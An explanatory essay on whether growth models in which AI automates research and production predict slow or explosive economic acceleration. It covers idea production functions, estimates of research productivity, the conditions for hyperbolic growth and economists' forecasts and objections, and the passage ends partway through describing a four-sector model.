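# Whether growth models with automated ideas predict rapid or slow AI-driven economic acceleration

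## How growth models connect research, population and income

Growth models with automated ideas are mathematical models of an economy in which machines do some or all of the research that produces new technology. They extend an older theory that economists built to explain why rich countries grow richer at a fairly steady pace. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate much. In the older theory, long-run growth comes from new ideas, and the supply of new ideas depends on how many people are looking for them. If machines can also look for ideas, the supply of researchers is not limited by how many people a society raises and trains, and the usual reason to expect steady growth no longer applies.

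Economists disagree about what happens when AI automates research. In some models, output is invested in machines, the machines find ideas, and the ideas raise output, so growth speeds up until the equations break down. In others, machines can't do a few of the tasks, which hold back everything else, and growth rises slowly over decades. Both sides use nearly the same equations and disagree mostly about the values of a few parameters.

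### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computers and software. To raise the productivity of a million workers with computers, a firm has to buy a million computers, but a spreadsheet program needs to be written only once for a million workers to use it at the same time. Paul Romer built a growth model on this property in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2018. In an essay on Romer, Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts, minerals and sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each clinic needs its own supply of salts, but all clinics can use the same recipe.

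Because ideas are nonrival, a firm can double its output by building a second factory on identical land, with identical machines and as many workers again, while using the same blueprints. If the stock of ideas doubles along with these physical inputs, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns. In the simplest version, output equals A × W, where A is the stock of ideas and W is the number of production workers, so doubling both quadruples output.

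Income per person, which is that output divided by the population, depends on A, the whole stock of ideas, rather than on ideas per head. Capital is different because a worker gains only from the machines he or she has. A bigger population spreads a given stock of machines more thinly, but if it also finds more ideas, everyone in it can be richer.

### The idea production function

The equation for the rate of new ideas is the centre of the whole subject. In the form that this literature mostly uses, it reads

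Ȧ = ν L^λ A^(1−β)

- Ȧ is the amount by which the stock of ideas grows per year.
- L is research effort: the number of researchers, or of machines doing the same work.
- ν is a constant that sets the units.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the discoveries. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the discoveries, because some of them do the same work as others.
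- β measures diminishing returns to research, or how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

The exponent 1−β determines how the level of technology affects further progress. At β = 0, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks. Above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

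Now divide both sides by A, so that the left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = ν L^λ A^(−β)

Suppose this growth rate is constant. The right side must then be constant too, so the rise in L^λ has to offset exactly the fall in A^(−β). If research effort grows at the rate g_L, then L^λ grows at λ g_L, while A^(−β) shrinks at β g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L = r × g_L

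The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the long-run percentage rise in technology from 1 percent more research effort. Technology growth moves toward r × g_L from above or below. When technology grows faster than this rate, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. The reverse happens when technology grows more slowly, and growth picks up.

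If r = 0.32, a common estimate for the whole economy, and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. If research effort then stops growing, nothing offsets the falling A^(−β), and growth declines toward zero because a fixed number of people is working on an ever harder problem. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the values behind r = 0.32, growth of 1.3 percent halves in about 25 years and drops below 0.3 percent within a century. After a hundred years, technology is at about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with about 3.6 times if effort had kept growing at 4 percent.

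Romer's model and most of its successors in the early 1990s set β to zero. A constant number of researchers could then sustain constant growth forever, and doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, because research effort had multiplied many times over while the growth rate had not changed. He therefore let β be greater than zero. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth, because it comes from deliberate research inside the model but lasts only while research effort keeps growing.

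A country can increase its research effort by moving a larger share of its people into research or by training its researchers better, but both have limits. The share cannot pass 100 percent, and according to Jones's 2022 review, more schooling makes researchers more productive but people can spend only so many years in school. In the long run, research effort can therefore keep growing only if the population grows. With a constant share in research, effort grows as fast as the population, and long-run growth in income per person equals r times population growth. If the population grows 1 percent a year and r = 0.32, income per person grows by only about a third of a percent a year. The link between population and income growth may also explain much of human history before 1900, which is discussed with the models of machine populations.

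### Lasting growth and one-time gains

The difference between a lasting rise in the growth rate and a one-time rise in income that takes a long time to arrive explains why a third of a percent is so far below 2 percent.

If a country doubles its research effort overnight and effort then keeps growing at the old rate of 4 percent, technology growth with λ = 1 also doubles at once, from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. As the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas, growth falls back to 1.3 percent. Technology ends up about 25 percent better than it would otherwise have been (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25), but it grows no faster. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

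How long growth takes to fall back to its long-run rate depends heavily on β. Jones considers an economy whose technology growth has been raised from its long-run rate of 1 percent to 2 percent. With β = 3, growth is halfway back after 14 years, but with β = 0.2 that takes 203 years. So in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly (a low β), a one-time gain can look like a permanent acceleration for the lifetime of anyone now alive.

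Jones attributes most US growth since about 1950 to one-time changes. Of the 2 percent a year, he assigns 0.5 points to rising education and 0.2 to the rising share of people in work. The other 1.3 points are total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more capital or labour does not explain. Within TFP, he attributes 0.3 points to better use of talent and resources, largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, 0.7 to the growing share of people in research, and only 0.3 to a growing population. He describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and he assumed a returns figure of one third rather than estimating it. A different assumption would shift points between research share and population growth, but it would not change the contributions from education, employment and better use of talent and resources, which all have limits.

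If that is right, growth stayed at 2 percent partly by luck, because one-time gains happened to follow each other closely. Growth should slow as those gains run out, unless there is a new source of research effort. Jones names two possible sources, AI and talented people whom poverty or discrimination has kept out of research.

### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

The argument so far depends on the value of β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard attempt to measure it. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of effective researchers. If β were zero, this ratio would stay constant.

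For the US economy as a whole, the 2017 working-paper version by Bloom and colleagues measures research output as TFP growth in each decade. It measures research input by dividing national spending on research and development, software and other creative work by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which accounts for differences in ability that a headcount would miss. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth has fallen slightly. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

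The best-known case in the study is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of 35 percent a year held for decades. The authors added up research spending at some 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and found that effective research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The increase ranges from 8-fold under a narrow definition of research spending to 26-fold under a broad one.

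Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows gives β. For chips, that is about 7 percent over 35 percent, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5 percent over 1.5 percent, which the draft put at 3.4 and the published article at 3.1. With λ = 1, the returns to research r are 1/0.2 = 5 for chips and 1/3.1 = 0.32 for the economy. Later models of AI and growth use both numbers, and the sixteenfold gap between them explains much of the disagreement over how fast AI could make the economy grow.

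Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have the gentlest diminishing returns, because chip research expanded so quickly. Better chips were worth so much that firms used up the easy ideas very fast, though each further improvement still required comparatively little extra research. Estimates of β vary widely in other fields. Most estimates for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7, though one for cotton is negative, and firm-level data give values around 1. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive after that. No single β describes research in general, and an average over past industries may be a poor guide to whatever fields machines end up researching. Estimates for AI software are more contested.

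Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper by Bloom and colleagues objects to treating exponential growth as the natural yardstick. Chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it finds it unsurprising that the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million times the original density, takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, and Bloom and colleagues half concede it, remarking that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the objection doesn't change β. In the equation, a β of 0.2 for chips makes the exponent on A equal to 0.8. Because this is positive, past discoveries did help chip researchers add more transistors each year, but not enough to maintain the percentage growth rate without more researchers. For the whole economy the exponent is about −2, which means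 that even absolute gains have become harder to achieve.

The economy-wide figure is less well supported than the one for chips. TFP changes for reasons unrelated to ideas, such as firms making better use of the workers they have. American growth also draws on foreign research, which the input measure leaves out. And if the statistics missed a larger share of research in the 1930s than they do today, true research effort has grown more slowly than 4.3 percent and the true r is higher than 0.32. I would be surprised if such corrections brought β down to zero, but they could easily move it by a third either way.

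Steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/β, so most authors set λ to 1. This matters little as long as research effort grows a few percent a year. However, a constant λ also implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that extrapolation implausible, since researchers can work in parallel only as far as a problem splits into separate pieces. Its author still thinks that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, but bases this on a less secure argument than the usual one.

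### Tasks and substitution

The equations above treat labour as a single input. To study automation, economists divide production into tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Automation means that a task passes from people to machines, which raises f. Under full automation, machines can do every task.

How much output gains from this depends on how the tasks fit together. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily plenty of one input makes up for scarcity of another. Formally, if machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms raise their ratio of machine work to human work by σ percent. The definition hides how much is at stake, so consider an economy with just two equally important tasks. Machines do an amount M of the first and people do an amount H of the second. Output is

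Y = [½ M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, this formula becomes the square root of M × H. In this example, M, H and Y all start at 1, and the human task stays fixed while the machines improve.

| σ | Output when M rises 100-fold | Output when M rises a million-fold | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

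At σ = 0.5 the machines can improve forever and output never quite doubles. The human task is a weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits the total. Above 1 there is no such limit, and abundant machine work simply takes over. The row for 0.9 deserves a second look. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but a ceiling at 512 times today's output would not trouble anybody for a very long time. It matters a great deal, then, whether σ is 0.5 or 0.9, and knowing only that it is below 1 settles rather little. (What economists have actually estimated is a question of its own.)

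An example from Jones suggests a low value for computing. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Although the computer can invert a matrix instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

The two-task economy also distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often conflate when discussing AI. Better machines at the first task raise M. Machines that learn the second task as well raise f, which has a much larger effect. If both tasks improve 100-fold, output rises 100-fold whatever the value of σ. Research also consists of several tasks, such as choosing a question, running the experiment and judging the result. The L in the idea production function may itself be a bundle of tasks that includes weak links, and σ in research may differ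 from σ in the production of goods.

### Constant, rising and hyperbolic growth

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) classifies the possible paths of technology by the elasticity of Ȧ, the flow of new ideas, with respect to A, the stock of ideas. This elasticity is the percentage by which the flow rises when the stock rises by 1 percent. If it is below 1, growth slows toward zero unless something from outside, such as more researchers, sustains it. If it is exactly 1, technology grows at a constant rate. If it is above 1, growth accelerates on its own.

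In the plain idea production function with a fixed number of researchers, this elasticity is 1−β, so growth fizzles for any positive β. But if better technology also produces machines that can do research, the stock of ideas affects the flow of new ones in a second way. The strength of this effect adds to the first, and the sum can exceed 1 even though ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues add that the sum can change over time. The feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate growth for a while, then weaken as some scarce input begins to limit it.

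If the growth rate climbs from 2 percent to 5 percent and stays there, or even rises by a percentage point every decade forever, output is still finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level of output itself, and output reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. For example, suppose growth starts at 2 percent and doubles each time output doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third a little over 6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy would reach the singularity, since the equation must stop being true before then, but a model with a singularity does predict that growth becomes very fast before something intervenes.

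Explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates, at which output doubles in under three years. In a 2021 forecast, Tom Davidson gave a probability of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach that rate by 2100, according to the review *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023). Definitions vary, though. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* sets the threshold at 20 percent, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the rate is.

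The two can occur decades apart. In the example with a singularity after 50 years, growth is only 4 percent in year 25 and does not reach 30 percent until about year 47.

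## Why machines that multiply like a population could make growth explode

For most of history, an economy that produced more food could support more people. Labour was therefore an accumulable input, one that a society can increase by investing its output. Machines are accumulable today, but human labour is not, because rich societies do not use extra income to have more children. The strongest argument for explosive growth is that AI would make labour accumulable again, and its supporters cite the period when labour was last accumulable as evidence.

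### When output fed population

Michael Kremer gave a simple account of early growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and in a society near subsistence more output feeds more people, who then have more ideas. To see how strong this loop is, write output as

Y = A L^α

where A is technology, L is the population and the amount of land is fixed. The exponent α is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more of the accumulable inputs, which here are people. It is below 1 because a larger population has to share the same land. If the population adjusts until everyone has just enough to live on, L is proportional to Y (written L ∝ Y), and the equation becomes

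L ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0.75, a doubling of technology eventually raises the population 16-fold, since the people whom better technology feeds also farm and feed others. If a constant share of them look for ideas, the idea production function gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

The first part of the exponent comes from the extra researchers and the second from ideas getting harder to find. When the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology grow faster. In terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β, that happens when

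α + r > 1

With α = 0.75 and the modern estimate of r = 0.32, the sum is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same equations for an automated economy, with capital in place of people.

Growth did accelerate. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Davidson also describes a more direct test by Kremer, who compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But five regions is a small sample, and those that began with more people probably also had more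 land and more kinds of crops and animals, which could have helped technology in other ways.

Around 1880, families in industrial countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous. Capital was the only input to production that still accumulated, and its α is about one third. Even if research effort had kept pace with output, α + r would have been only about 0.65.

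The timing fits, because growth in the leading countries stopped accelerating at about that time and has stayed near 2 percent. Davidson doubts that the main cause was instead that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the measured fall in research productivity if population had still risen with output. In those models, the drop in fertility would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. This argument rests on models, and he concedes that the cause remains uncertain. The cause matters for AI because a new supply of labour would restart the acceleration only if it stopped because population no longer rose with output.

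### Buying labour with output

Today's output depends on capital K and labour L roughly as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

with α about one third. If firms double their machines while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

Now suppose that firms can buy AI-run robots that do any job a person can do. Total labour is then people plus robots, and once robots greatly outnumber people, it is practically just the number of robots. Firms divide their investment between robots and ordinary equipment in whatever proportion earns most, so both grow in step with the total capital stock. Labour has become a form of capital, and the equation turns into

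Y ∝ A × K^α × K^(1−α) = A × K

The exponent on accumulable inputs has risen from one third to 1, and doubling the capital stock, robots included, doubles output. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

g_K = s × (Y/K) − δ

Since Y/K is proportional to A, the growth rate now depends on the level of technology. Suppose a unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year, a quarter of output goes into investment, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 percent. If technology doubles, growth rises to 15 percent, and if it doubles again, to 35 percent. In today's economy, the same two doublings would raise income but not the long-run growth rate.

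With human researchers who improve technology by 1.3 percent a year, however, two doublings take more than a century. Whether growth explodes sooner depends on how much a machine worker costs at the start. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use US figures for capital and the workforce to model an economy whose technology never improves. They find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the economy saves. They assume that the human brain does about 10^15 computing operations per second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. At the chip prices they used, an AI worker would cost about $15,000, which meets the condition if the economy saves 20 percent of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country.

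If the brain does ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates, the same condition requires the economy to invest all of its output. Robot bodies would add to the cost, while cheaper chips would reduce it. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that adding AI workers is not quite like adding people. When a population doubles, it can double its output by supplying the same goods to twice as many consumers. AI workers do not count as consumers in this calculation, so doubling output would require each person to consume twice as much. The incomes of the richest people show that consumption per person could rise this much, but it would be harder if AI did not also speed up research.

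*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a similar estimate for physical robots. A $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might do the work of five people paid $50,000 each, and after $25,000 a year in running costs it would pay for itself in less than six months. If owners reinvested all the returns, the number of robots could double twice a year. This estimate assumes that the robots' work stays as valuable as the work of $50,000 employees is today, which may be reasonable for the first robots. As robots multiply, however, their labour becomes cheaper until the supply of buildings, equipment and materials catches up.

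Growth could explode without a sudden breakthrough. The economist Robin Hanson observed in 2001 that wages rise with technology, while the cost of a given robot, measured in goods, need not. Trammell and Korinek build this into a model and conclude that if firms can make machines for every job at a fixed price, however high, rising wages will eventually make the machines worth buying. This argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and is consistent with an explosion several centuries from now.

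### Automating production, research or both

The robots discussed so far only produce goods. Trammell and Korinek treat production and research separately, and whether machines take over one or the other makes a large difference to growth.

| Work that machines do | When growth is hyperbolic | Result at r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Not with steady technology growth | Growth keeps rising, but output is finite at every date |
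| Research only | r above 1 | A temporary surge, then growth slightly above its old rate |
| Both | Any r above 0 | Hyperbolic growth |

With production alone automated, the growth rate itself grows at about the same rate as technology. Fixed natural resources would eventually stop this acceleration. If land and other resources earn 5 percent of income, a bit more than they do now, α is 0.95 instead of 1, and growth eventually settles at g_A/(1−α), or 20 times the growth rate of technology. That is 26 percent a year if technology grows at 1.3 percent. Growth would approach this level slowly, taking roughly 80 years to climb from about 6 percent to 15 percent in the example above with the resource limit added.

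If machines take over research but not production, people still limit how much the economy can make. Capital then grows with A × L, and substituting it for researchers in the idea production function gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ

Technology accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, only if r is above 1. At r = 1/3, automating research only raises long-run technology growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. There could still be a large surge before growth settles at that rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months.

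They also give reasons why r might be higher for machines. As the research workforce expanded, the average ability of researchers probably fell, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) correct for this decline and get an r of about 0.6. Laboratories could avoid such a decline by copying their best AI system as often as they liked. A single large system may also combine more ideas than many separate brains that communicate slowly. For chips alone, r is already about 5, but technology in general would not advance that easily just because chips do.

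Other economists explain the past century's steady growth without assuming a shortage of researchers, and in their models automating research raises growth much less. Research may have a maximum speed, perhaps because each experiment has to wait for the last one, in which case the growth rate would approach a ceiling however many researchers there were. The usual estimates of r cannot rule this out, because λ and β could both be close to zero. Alternatively, firms might not pay for much faster research. An innovator earns profits only until someone else's better product replaces its own, so if innovations arrive too quickly, none of them earns back its cost.

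When machines do both kinds of work, these doubts about research matter less, because robots can multiply even if ideas come slowly. Machine labour doesn't have to replace people perfectly either. Erdil and Besiroglu note that at r = 0.32, the condition α + r > 1 holds for any α above 0.68, so scarce inputs can reduce the returns to investment considerably and the condition will still hold.

### How fast hyperbolic growth becomes explosive

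A single equation describes this kind of growth. Let X be output, in units that make it equal to 1 at the start, and suppose that

Ẋ = g X^Φ

The initial growth rate is g. Dividing both sides by X shows that growth at any later time is g X^(Φ−1), which rises with output whenever Φ is greater than 1. The solution is

X(t) = [1 − (Φ−1) g t]^(−1/(Φ−1))

Output becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

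T = 1/((Φ−1) g)

With g = 2 percent and Φ = 1.5, T is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. Growth reaches 4 percent in year 50, 8 percent in year 75 and 20 percent in year 90. Other values of Φ give very different growth paths from the same 2 percent start.

| Φ | Output becomes infinite in year | Growth reaches 30 percent in year | Output by then (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 93 | 225 |
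| 1.24 | 208 | 194 | about 80,000 |
| 1.1 | 500 | 467 | about 580 billion |

All four rows are hyperbolic, but in the last one the economy would almost certainly run into physical limits before growth became explosive. The table includes 1.24 because that value follows from the standard estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu show that Φ = 2 − 1/d, where d is the percentage by which output rises when every accumulable input, including research, rises by 1 percent. With α = 1 and r = 0.32, d is 1.32 and Φ is about 1.24.

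The feedback between ideas and output would take almost two centuries to raise growth from 2 percent to 30 percent. But full automation would also raise the starting growth rate, because cheap robots add labour immediately. Under the same equation, growth that starts at 10 percent reaches 30 percent in 28 years, and growth that starts at 20 percent gets there in about 7. So at the usual estimate of r, a forecast of explosive growth within a decade or two depends at least as much on the price of the first robots as on automated research.

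### The record since antiquity

In 2020, David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Davidson reports that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. The model's median estimate for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

The model behind these dates uses no evidence about AI and assumes that extra output still produces extra people, which stopped being true in the rich countries around 1880. It therefore predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. It also predicts slower growth around the Industrial Revolution than actually occurred. Because of these errors, Davidson does not trust the extrapolation by itself, and thinks it would become relevant again only if machines could replace human workers.

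The ancient figures are also weak, because historians reconstruct world output in 5000 BCE from rough guesses about population and living standards. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about whether such figures are reliable and whether they show gradual acceleration, citing Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). In 2000, Hanson had proposed instead that growth came in separate phases of hunting, farming and industry. Growth was roughly steady within each phase and much faster than in the one before. If that is right, fitting a smooth curve to all of history wrongly treats a few jumps as a continuous feedback loop, so the curve's end date is meaningless.

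According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth emphasizes a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. The apparent rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 could be one slow jump. He thinks that both the feedback loop and structural changes mattered, and that the data are too poor to show how much each contributed. But even if growth came in separate phases, anyone who expects it to stay at 2 percent would have to explain why it jumped before and will not jump again. The case for explosive growth from AI also doesn't depend on ancient history, because the robot economy follows from the equations economists use to model twentieth-century growth.

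### A century of research in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the standard idea production function to estimate how much research machines would have to do to change the world quickly. It sets λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is about 0.31. It defines a century of progress as 100 years of technology growth at 1.25 percent a year, which makes technology about 3.5 times better.

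To fit that into ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast. An immediate tenfold speed-up takes 21.5 times as much research effort, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort then has to grow 40 percent a year, or another 29-fold over the decade. In total, research effort has to rise about 600-fold.

In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human research effort and then grows fivefold every year for ten years, a total increase of about 10^7. That would make technology about 50 times better, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. Even if the increase in effort were a thousand times smaller, the decade would still produce a century's worth of progress. A later passage puts the low end of the increase in effort at ten billion, which does not match the paper's table.

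That margin depends on applying the usual equation to far more researchers than the world has ever had. With λ = 0.75, multiplying research effort by 10^7 speeds up progress almost 180,000-fold before ideas start to get harder to find. A footnote in the paper uses an alternative suggested by Trammell, in which extra researchers become less and less useful because the remaining work has to happen in sequence. The same rise in effort then speeds up technology only about 13-fold, even if ideas never get harder to find. If they do, the case for explosive growth is no longer clear, by the paper's own account. Both versions fit the same effect of extra researchers at today's numbers, so it is hard to tell from past research which is right. The calculation also covers technology rather than output, and better designs raise output only once someone builds and uses them.

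### What the forecasters conclude

Davidson thinks there is a more than one in three chance that growth would become explosive if AI-run robots could do every job more cheaply than people. He finds the growth models persuasive but takes several objections seriously, including that current data show no sign of acceleration and that a few tasks might resist automation. He thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but says he spent very little time on that question.

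Economists who forecast long-run growth have been far more cautious. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, all the experts thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes, so it is better evidence of what economists expect by default than of what they would expect if machines did every job.

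Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not (33 to 66 percent on their scale) if AI that can do most or all work arrives. They call estimates below 20 percent unreasonably low. In their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, their summary for general readers, puts these odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". The first estimate assumes that such AI arrives, while the other two include the chance that it doesn't, so all three can be close to a half only if its arrival this century is nearly certain. The figures are better read as rough judgements than as calculated results.

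Their main reason for confidence is that many different growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the models all assume that labour is the only important input investment cannot increase. AI produces explosive growth in them by removing that limit. If the economy has another limit that matters less today only because labour is scarcer, the models could all be wrong for the same reason. Erdil and Besiroglu examine several candidates, including regulation and energy, and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

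### Objections to the method

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond rejects this way of forecasting. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that equations of the form Y = A × K can show by how much. In such models, diminishing returns to investment make growth fade if α, the exponent on K, is slightly below 1, but output rapidly approaches infinity if α is slightly above 1. Nobody can measure α for an economy of robots precisely enough to know which case applies.

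The objection is sound for an economy that can only accumulate machines. When machines also do research, the threshold for explosive growth is α + r = 1, so with r at 0.32 a small error in α doesn't change whether the model predicts an explosion. Hammond replies that r would drift toward zero as AI researchers became abundant. He cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity is falling, but an r of 0.32 already accounts for that decline, and a fall toward zero would be a further deterioration. That could still happen, since economists have measured r while research effort grew by about 4 percent a year, and nobody knows what it would be if effort grew a hundred times faster.

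Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its revenue in better ways of making pizza and grow ever faster, until its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers. Those methods are not much use for making hamburgers, so research has to start again there. In some growth models, new products keep arriving and spread research so thinly that the growth rate stays constant. Davidson examined a leading model of this kind, by Pietro Peretto, and found its implications hard to believe. It requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and it implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms. Still, the model led him to think steady growth was more likely than he had before.

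Limited demand could also hold back growth. Hammond argues that production has value only because people want it, and that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the economy would end up with unwanted factories and collapsing profits. People also have only 24 hours a day to consume. Statisticians count new machines as output, so growth could be explosive for some years while firms built robots to build more robots. But investors would pay for this only if they expected someone to want the eventual products, and a fixed number of people may not want a thousand times as much of everything.

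Hammond himself forecasts a series of accelerations as AI spreads from one part of the economy to the next, each fading when its gains are used up. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year. But a temporary acceleration can also be explosive if it is large enough. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, in which machines do 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and all the workers move to the remaining 10 percent. Output rises 100-fold and then stops growing. If that took less than about 18 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year. They trust this argument less than their others because it assumes practically unlimited machine work. If AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

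## How partly automated research could be enough for explosive growth

Nobody knows when, or whether, machines will be able to do every job, so Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek calculated how much automation short of that would make growth keep accelerating. They estimate that automating 13 percent of the tasks people do now would be enough, if machines take over the same share in every sector, including research.

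The figure is low because the model treats AI's own technology separately from the rest. Research on software and computer chips directly raises how much work machines can do, and chip research has produced far larger gains than research in general. The figure also depends on a favourable assumption, σ = 1, about how machine and human work combine, under which scarce human work never caps output.

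*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, compares the model in their paper with a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the 2019 model, a single exponent determines whether a machine's progress dies away or goes to infinity. The new model derives that exponent from the returns to research, labour's share of income and the automated share of tasks, which economists can at least try to measure.

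### Four sectors and two feedback loops

The model has three kinds of research and one sector that makes everything else.

- Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so the same chips do more work.
- Hardware research makes chips better, so the same money buys more computing.
- General research improves all other technology.
- Final production combines technology, capital and labour into goods and services, and the economy invests part of this output in machines and chips.

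Machine labour, M, is the work that all AI systems together can do, counted in equivalent human workers. It is a product:

M = S × H × C

S is the efficiency of AI software, H is the amount of computing a dollar buys, and C is the stock of chips, measured by what it cost. If all three double, machine labour rises eightfold.

In the technological feedback loop, machine labour improves software and chips, which in turn provide more machine labour. This loop could run inside a few AI and chip companies while the rest of the economy hardly changed. In the economic loop, machine labour raises output, either by producing goods or by improving general technology, and the extra output pays for more chips. Each loop strengthens the other, because better software raises the value of every chip the economy buys.

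### When the loops sustain themselves

Suppose machine labour, M, rises by 1 percent. With σ = 1, effort in each field of research is M^f × N^(1−f), where N is the number of people in the field and f is its automated share, so effort rises by f percent. Over the long run, this improves technology by r × f percent, where r is the returns to research.

- Software improves by r_S f_S percent and hardware by r_H f_H percent. Both add directly to machine labour.
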